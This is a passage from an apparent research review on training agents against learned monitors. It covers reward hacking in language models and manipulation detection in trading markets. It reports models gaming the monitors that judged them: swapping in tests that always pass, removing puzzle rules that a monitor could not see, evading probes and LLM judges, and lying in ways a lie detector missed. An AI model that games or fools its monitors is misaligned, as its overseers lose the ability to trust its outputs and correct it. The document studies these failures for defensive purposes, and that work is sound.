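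With probes, dropping flagged answers eliminated representation drift, but some models still learned the loophole by writing answers that the probe had misclassified from the start. Dropping flagged answers brought no benefit with judges.

Dropping cheating answers from training failed in four of ten runs even with perfect labels. The labels counted an answer as cheating only if it replaced the tests and would have failed the real ones. Correct programs that also replaced the tests stayed in training and earned full reward, so replacing the tests became more common. A developer of a trading agent could make the same mistake by dropping only the episodes in which misleading orders moved the price. The agent would still learn from episodes in which it placed such orders but profited some other way.

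Dropping data can work better when the rejection rule is based on a forecast of how learning from the data would change the agent. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested such a rule in small reinforcement-learning environments, rejecting steps forecast to lead the agent toward cheating. Discarding those steps worked better than replacing their rewards with large negative ones.

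Wong and colleagues applied their lessons to the other two tasks by lowering thresholds, using easier problems, and either choosing a stronger judge or dropping what the probe flagged. In the medical task, both monitors reduced agreement with wrong guesses to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge eliminated the cheating, but the probe barely reduced it. The probe had caught 68% of invented biographies before training, but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. The judge prevented cheating, but the share of correct facts reached only 32%, compared with 49% for models trained without the loophole.

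### A monitor with one blind spot

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor whose errors were purely systematic. The model solved arithmetic puzzles and could edit the program that checked its answers. The monitor caught every answer in which the model replaced the check with one that always passed, but it caught no other form of cheating.

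When penalized, the model completely stopped using that trick. Instead, it removed the rule that each number must appear exactly once in about 26% of its answers, up from 1.6% before this training. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the puzzle task, instead penalized models based on whether they had actually cheated. This suppressed cheating while the models kept improving at the puzzles. For one model, larger penalties also reduced cheating on two other sets of coding problems, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. So a larger penalty can help when the labels are right, even on tasks outside training, but it doesn't fix a monitor's failure to detect some cheating.

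Ward and colleagues deliberately chose monitors and tasks for which penalties fail, so the 26% is not an estimate of how often penalties fail in practice. They also propose a method that keeps the monitor out of the reward. It adds two small sets of parameters to the network and lets flagged answers update only one of them, which the developer deletes after training. The finished model cheated in 1.6% of answers and solved 79% of the puzzles, up from 60%.

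During this training, the model kept using the trick the monitor could detect, and the undetected trick never spread. This suggests that the penalty had pushed the model toward the undetected trick. A developer could try the method on a trading agent whose policy is a neural network, but the method depends on the detected and undetected forms of cheating having enough in common. In one small test task, when the researchers swapped which forms the monitor could detect, the finished model cheated about 60% of the time.

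### When monitored training produced honesty

Results with a lie detector are more hopeful. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used one to help label answers as good or bad, then trained models on the labels. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector missed lies at random, lying would score higher on average than telling the truth only when the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. But models that learned from their own attempts lied in more than 85% of answers once it caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, probably because they favored the kinds of lies it missed.

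With a detector above that level, the models mostly became honest. Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a stronger penalty for moving away from that starting point brought deception close to zero. A trading developer could do something similar by first training an agent restricted to honest actions, as Byrd did, then allowing more actions while penalizing departures from its earlier behavior. This penalty would also discourage legitimate new strategies.

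Cundy and Gleave describe a warning sign for developers. One model lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, though many scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but caused more false alerts. If a trading agent's scores cluster just below an alert threshold, its developer should be suspicious.

### Evasion that carries over to other monitors

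To see whether evading one monitor helps a model evade others, Wong and colleagues looked at three runs that used Qwen3 235B as the judge. Its accuracy fell by 43 points. They then had three other judges, which had played no part in that training, assess the same runs, and their accuracy fell by 34, 33 and 30 points. (The paper prints these drops as percentages without saying whether they are relative, but its other differences are percentage points, so these probably are too.)

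At least two thirds of the loss in accuracy therefore carried over to the three held-out judges. If the drops start from the accuracies measured before training, these judges ended between 53% and 59%, not much better than chance. The estimates are rough, since they come from three runs and the 95% intervals stretch from 12 to 51 points. The judges may also have shared weaknesses, because all of them were language models with the same instructions.

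A low score from a held-out detector that resembles the training detector is thus weak evidence that a trading agent is honest, although a high score would still be a reason to stop and investigate. TradeGauntlet's learned detector worked better as a held-out check, but it differed more from the hand-written rules than these judges differ from one another, and it had trained on similar schedules. A developer should choose a held-out detector by how much its information differs from the training detector's, even if a more similar one looks more accurate.

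### How far the results apply to trading

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) found in *FRAUD-RLA* that reinforcement learning can also get fraudulent card payments past fraud classifiers, so the mechanism isn't limited to language models. There are still good reasons to expect evasion to be harder in trading.

A model can easily add an explanation to a program without disabling the loophole. A manipulator disguising its orders has to keep enough of the misleading signal to move prices, and Wang and Wellman's altered orders lost much of their effect. A surveillance detector also receives only orders, so the agent can't get a favorable classification by explaining them.

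In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the model never used the loophole, but the probe's detection rate on known examples of cheating fell from 89% to 48% because the model's activations had changed. This representation drift doesn't affect a fixed detector that reads orders, which gives the same order stream the same score whatever happens inside the agent.

But labels are much worse in trading than in coding. Hidden tests can settle whether a program works, but no such test reveals whether a trader placed an order intending to cancel it. The coding loophole also never earned more than a correct solution, though it succeeded more often. Manipulation can earn far more than honest trading, so deterring it requires a larger penalty. Wong and colleagues recommend setting low thresholds and accepting many false alerts. This could mean that a legitimate market maker is often flagged, much as the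 probe flagged 40% of honest answers.

A human manipulator also has a financial incentive to adapt, and can change markets or methods whenever the detector changes. But a human may get only a limited number of attempts against a real detector, while an agent in its developer's simulator has no such limit. Lunghi and colleagues point out, for example, that card fraudsters have a limited number of cards and may lose them.

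For an honest developer, the most important unknown is how much profit manipulation still makes when it is well disguised. The language-model results are a reason to measure this before relying on the penalty, because a small model found its monitors' weaknesses within 400 training steps, or about 100,000 answers, without being told to look for them.

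## Observation of real markets: what surveillance data can and cannot show

Records from real markets show that manipulation happens and that detectors can find some of it, but they don't show whether a trained agent has ever evaded a learned detector. To determine this, an observer would need to know who placed each order, which orders were manipulative and how the trader's program was trained, and outsiders rarely know even who placed the orders.

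### Orders without names

Public order data don't identify traders, which is why Byrd had to simulate his labelled examples.

Such data can still show where faking an order-book imbalance might be profitable. Nandi and colleagues used one day of Nasdaq trading in five stocks to measure how the midpoint moved in the second after an imbalance appeared. In Intel and Microsoft, which usually had a spread of one tick, a change in the imbalance from 0 to 1 was associated with average rises of 0.35 and 0.48 half-spreads, respectively. In Apple, Amazon and Google, which had wider spreads at the time, the rise was 0.03 or less. Spoofing may therefore be much more profitable in some stocks than in others, but the figures don't show whether any of the imbalances were fake.

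Regulators hold better data. In *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) used the Canadian regulator's records for 127 stocks from May 2010 to July 2011, which give each trader a masked but consistent identifier. They looked for a pattern taken from American court cases, in which a trader posts a genuine order on one side of the market and a larger one on the other, then cancels the larger one once the genuine order has traded or been withdrawn. They found an average of 128 such attempts per stock per day, and the genuine order traded in five of them.

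These patterns are suspicious but do not prove an offense. Brogaard and colleagues used strict criteria to exclude market makers, so they expect to have missed some spoofing.

### Selection in enforcement labels

Confirmed cases are much rarer. Milbank's *Spoofing under US and UK law* counts 15 criminal cases and 61 CFTC civil actions over spoofing in American derivatives since the ban took effect in 2011. The totals have presumably grown since that count, but if the Canadian figures are even roughly typical, a handful of cases a year can't cover much of the spoofing that occurs.

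A single case, such as Sarao's, can supply thousands of labelled orders, but they all come from one trader and one program. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) concludes that regulatory cases offer too little information to learn from, and treats detection as a search for unusual patterns without labels. *Detecting Layering and Spoofing in Markets* (Do and Putniņš, 2023) uses prosecuted cases instead. Investigators in those cases had evidence beyond the order stream, such as messages and testimony, so the labels are better than a researcher's guess.

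But the labels cover only people who were caught. Suppose 100 traders manipulate a market, half of them crudely and half subtly, and investigators catch 40% of the crude manipulators and 2% of the subtle ones. That gives 20 crude cases and one subtle one. A detector trained on these cases might recognize 95% of crude manipulation and 10% of subtle manipulation. Its recall on similar prosecuted cases would be 91%, but it would recognize only about 52 of the 100 manipulators.

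This is bad for a surveillance desk and worse for a developer who uses the detector's score as a penalty, because the agent can choose subtle manipulation. The bias may also reinforce itself, since today's alerts influence which cases investigators open next.

### An index-options case from India

*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) used unusually good labels, which came from an interim order that India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued against the trading firm Jane Street in July 2025. The order listed 18 days on which the firm had allegedly traded the shares in a bank index to profit on options on that index. The order is contested, and its claims are a regulator's allegations, not court findings.

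The main detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary data and flags whatever it reproduces badly. Its inputs are an option's price, its implied volatility, and how fast its sensitivity to the index is changing. Chen and Hybinette trained it on data from 2022, set the thresholds on data from 2023, and tested it on 209 trading days in 2024, ten of which were on SEBI's list. The table compares it with two other standard methods for finding outliers and with a version that uses separate autoencoders for calm and volatile markets.

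| Method | Listed days caught, of 10 | Days flagged, of 209 | Flagged days that were on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 | 41 | 24% |
| One-class support vector machine | 9 | 42 | 21% |
| Isolation forest | 8 | 31 | 26% |
| Separate autoencoders | 7 | 26 | 27% |

Flagging 41 days at random would catch about two of the ten, so the autoencoder did better than chance. Separating calm from volatile markets should have removed false alerts caused by ordinary turbulence. It did reduce the number of alerts, but the method also missed the listed day on which option sensitivities moved fastest.

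The selection of days affects both main figures. SEBI examined only the firm's 30 most profitable days minute by minute, so the detection rate of ten out of ten covers only very profitable days. A flagged day that had the same pattern but was less profitable would count as a false alert, so the true precision is at least 24%.

Chen and Hybinette argue that many of the 31 unconfirmed alerts may be undocumented manipulation, because the three features contributed to them in nearly the same proportions as on the listed days. This is weak evidence, since one model with three inputs flagged all of these days and some resemblance is therefore expected. The researchers concede that extreme days in general might share it. The two highest-scoring unconfirmed days were 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's election results came out.

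SEBI alleges sustained selling in the final hour of July 10, 2024 to influence the closing price, but the index barely moved in that hour. The aggressive trading was visible only in data that identified the participants, not in public prices. It made up more than 35% of all volume in futures on the index's shares. Several of the methods did not flag that day.

The researchers also tried their approach on a case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought in April 2026 against Harsh Patel, who allegedly drove up the price of thinly traded shares and sold them within minutes. The size of sudden price moves, the nearest equivalent of the feature used in India, identified the days of alleged manipulation barely better than chance. A score based on the shape of the rise and fall ranked a day with alleged manipulation above a day without it 91% of the time for one stock and 81%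 for another. A developer who borrowed a detector from another market could therefore penalize an agent for something that has little to do with manipulation in its own market.

### Detectors trained on invented manipulation

Most other researchers who use real order data have to add the manipulation themselves. In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) inserted spoofing patterns spread over several price levels into one day of Nasdaq data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. Their best model caught 95% of the manipulated sequences with a precision of 40%. Averaged over all thresholds, its precision was about 68%, compared with 25% for the same network without their training method.

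Orders inserted into a recording can't make the recorded traders react. The model therefore learns what the inserted orders look like, but not the price effect that makes spoofing harmful. Lin and Yang also chose data with no reported manipulation, but the examples labelled normal may still include manipulation that went unreported.

In *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques*, Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia trained classifiers on 10.8 million simulated orders, 43,877 of which came from spoofing. Their best classifier missed only 1.4% of the spoofing orders and raised almost no false alerts. They then ran the classifiers on real orders from Euronext Paris, but accuracy could not be measured there because the records mark whether an order came from a high-frequency firm, not whether it was manipulative. They also found that the classifier was sensitive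 to the details of its training data.

Fabre and Challet's price-forecasting network for cryptocurrency exchanges does not require such labels, but a trader who places a large order that could mislead the market may still want it filled.

Byrd mentions two earlier attempts to detect spoofing that used labeled data from real traders. In one, a decision tree designed by experts picked out likely spoofing in a Brazilian broker's private data. In the other, several classifiers recognized days on which Chinese regulators said spoofing had occurred.

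None of these results measures how well a detector performs against traders who adapt to it. Recorded orders do not change in response to a detector's scores, and a prosecuted case documents only past conduct. The Indian case comes closest to showing disguise. In SEBI's worked example, the market had opened sharply lower on earnings news, so the alleged buying looked like bargain hunting and the later fall seemed to reflect general market sentiment that day.

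### How traders reacted to enforcement

Brogaard and colleagues found evidence that real manipulators respond to the risk of punishment. In the five days after the SEC publicized a market manipulation case, the spoofing pattern became less common in Canadian stocks also listed in the United States, relative to stocks listed only in Canada.

That could mean less spoofing, or spoofing that no longer meets all six criteria. A trader who kept spoofing but changed one habit the researchers filter for would drop out of their count.

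The market's response to these announcements suggests that they deterred spoofing. Brogaard and colleagues use that response to estimate that spoofing raises volatility and trading costs, which implies that both fell when the spoofing count did. If spoofers had only changed their methods, other traders should have seen little benefit. The inference depends on the announcements affecting markets only through spoofing, which is plausible over five days but hard to prove.

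A penalized agent may not respond the same way, because it reacts to the detector's score and not to news about legal risk.

### Learned surveillance systems in use

Exchanges and banks have used learned detectors for years. Nasdaq introduced a deep-learning tool to flag suspicious trades in October 2019 (Fortune, 2019). Chen and Hybinette mention a method for spotting anomalies in data streams, which JPMorgan deployed to flag inappropriate trading behavior and for which it received a US patent in March 2026.

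Outsiders know little about how well market surveillance systems work. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) describes Nasdaq's SMARTS and the New York Stock Exchange's Mercury as powerful platforms with full order-book data that researchers can't validate because they are proprietary. The public therefore can't tell how often the operators retrain these systems, or whether anyone has tested them with agents trained to evade them.

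Exchanges have a reason to keep thresholds and features secret, but it doesn't apply to whether they do adversarial testing or how the detection rate changed when they did. Wang and Wellman published the change in detection rate for their simulated detectors.

### AI agents at a retail broker

Retail investors, as well as professional firms, can now use trading agents. According to Finder, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an outside AI agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a separate account on May 27, 2026. Nandi and colleagues cite a company announcement made four months later, on September 29, the first day of Robinhood's 2026 summit. At first, agents could trade only shares and could not sell short. Robinhood has since added options, crypto, and its own in-app agent.

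Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* explains that an agent can trade without asking for confirmation if the customer has told it to. The customer is responsible for the trades. In *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents".

A single retail account can't move Intel's share price much, but it may be able to move the price of a thinly traded stock or token, as Patel allegedly did. A trader can also push a price in one market to profit from options in another, as SEBI alleges in the Indian case.

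Unlike the agents in earlier sections, these are language models that customers direct in words, normally without a detector to train them against. The immediate concern is therefore unintended misconduct more than learned evasion. In simulations by Nandi and colleagues, a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced the number of sessions in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself from 10 of 30 to 2 of 30. The same reminder had no detectable benefit for Claude Haiku 5.5 and made it trade less.

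Robinhood's service could also produce evidence that order data lack. InvestmentNews reports that its support team can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent then did, which the company presents as a way to settle disputes. A surveillance team could use the same records to check whether someone had asked for a misleading order. The testimony of Coscia's programmer served a similar purpose in court.

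### What the rules ask of firms

American and European rules require firms to control, test and monitor automated trading, but mostly let them choose how. SEC Rule 15c3-5, from 2010, requires brokers that provide market access to have controls that act before an order reaches the market. FINRA Rule 3110 requires brokers to supervise their business, and in 2024 FINRA explained that existing obligations also apply when a firm uses generative AI. A broker's disclaimer about its customers' agents therefore doesn't remove its duties for the orders that pass through it.

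RTS 6, the European regulation whose surveillance duties the opening section described, also covers firms' algorithm testing, the adequacy of their surveillance, and the replay of order data.

Nandi and colleagues' summary of these rules does not mention training an agent against a surveillance score. This is unsurprising, since RTS 6 is from 2017 and Byrd believed his 2022 experiment was the first of its kind.

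Some general provisions are still relevant to training against a detector. FINRA's Notice 15-09, from 2015, suggests as good practice that people other than the developers test an algorithm. A low score from the detector used in training isn't an independent test, even if someone other than the developers runs it. A firm that also monitors the finished agent with that detector may struggle to show that its surveillance is adequate, which RTS 6 addresses. Neither text draws these conclusions, but a firm would have to respond if a supervisor did.

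### Would the training count for or against the firm?

No legal analysis seems to have settled this. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) is the closest work, though it is more general. It finds significant gaps in the European rules on AI trading, and distinguishes cases where people consciously misuse an algorithm from cases where the algorithm misbehaves on its own. Training against a surveillance score could belong to either category, since a manipulator and an honest developer may run identical code.

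The penalty is evidence that the firm tried to prevent manipulation, which helps the firm because American futures law has an intent requirement.

A prosecutor could instead argue that the same training records show the firm knew its agent might manipulate and rewarded it for looking innocent to the program meant to catch it. The claim of good faith would be much harder to sustain if the score fell while other traders' losses stayed high, and the firm had simulator logs showing this. So a firm that intends to rely on the penalty as a defense would be wise to keep the results of held-out tests, including the bad ones.

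Even a sincere firm might face a claim that it supervised the agent poorly. The law article *Spoofing and Layering* discusses this separate ground of liability alongside the prohibition itself. Azzutti proposes a definition of manipulation centered on harm, under which the reason for the penalty would matter less than whether the agent's orders misled anyone.

### Why the lack of a known case is weak evidence

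There appears to be no documented case of a trained agent evading a learned detector in a live market. This may be because few firms train agents this way and none has gone wrong. But successful evasion would also result in few or no documented cases, because an agent that gets a low score from the detector triggers no alert and gives nobody a reason to investigate.

Cases also take years to become public. The SEC filed the Patel complaint in April 2026, and one of the trading days in it was in October 2021. At that pace, a case about an agent deployed in 2025 would become public around 2030. Even then, it might not look like a case about evasion, because enforcement documents mostly describe orders and profits. Investigators would have to obtain the training code to learn that the reward included a detector's score.

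Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such evasion has already happened, and a 5% chance that the public would know by now if it had. The absence of a publicly known case should then lower the estimate from 50% to about 49%. If the chance of the public knowing were 80%, the estimate should fall to 17%.

A regulator could raise that chance by finding out which accounts run learned agents, scoring their past orders with a held-out detector, and checking whether the low-scoring agents affected the prices other traders got.
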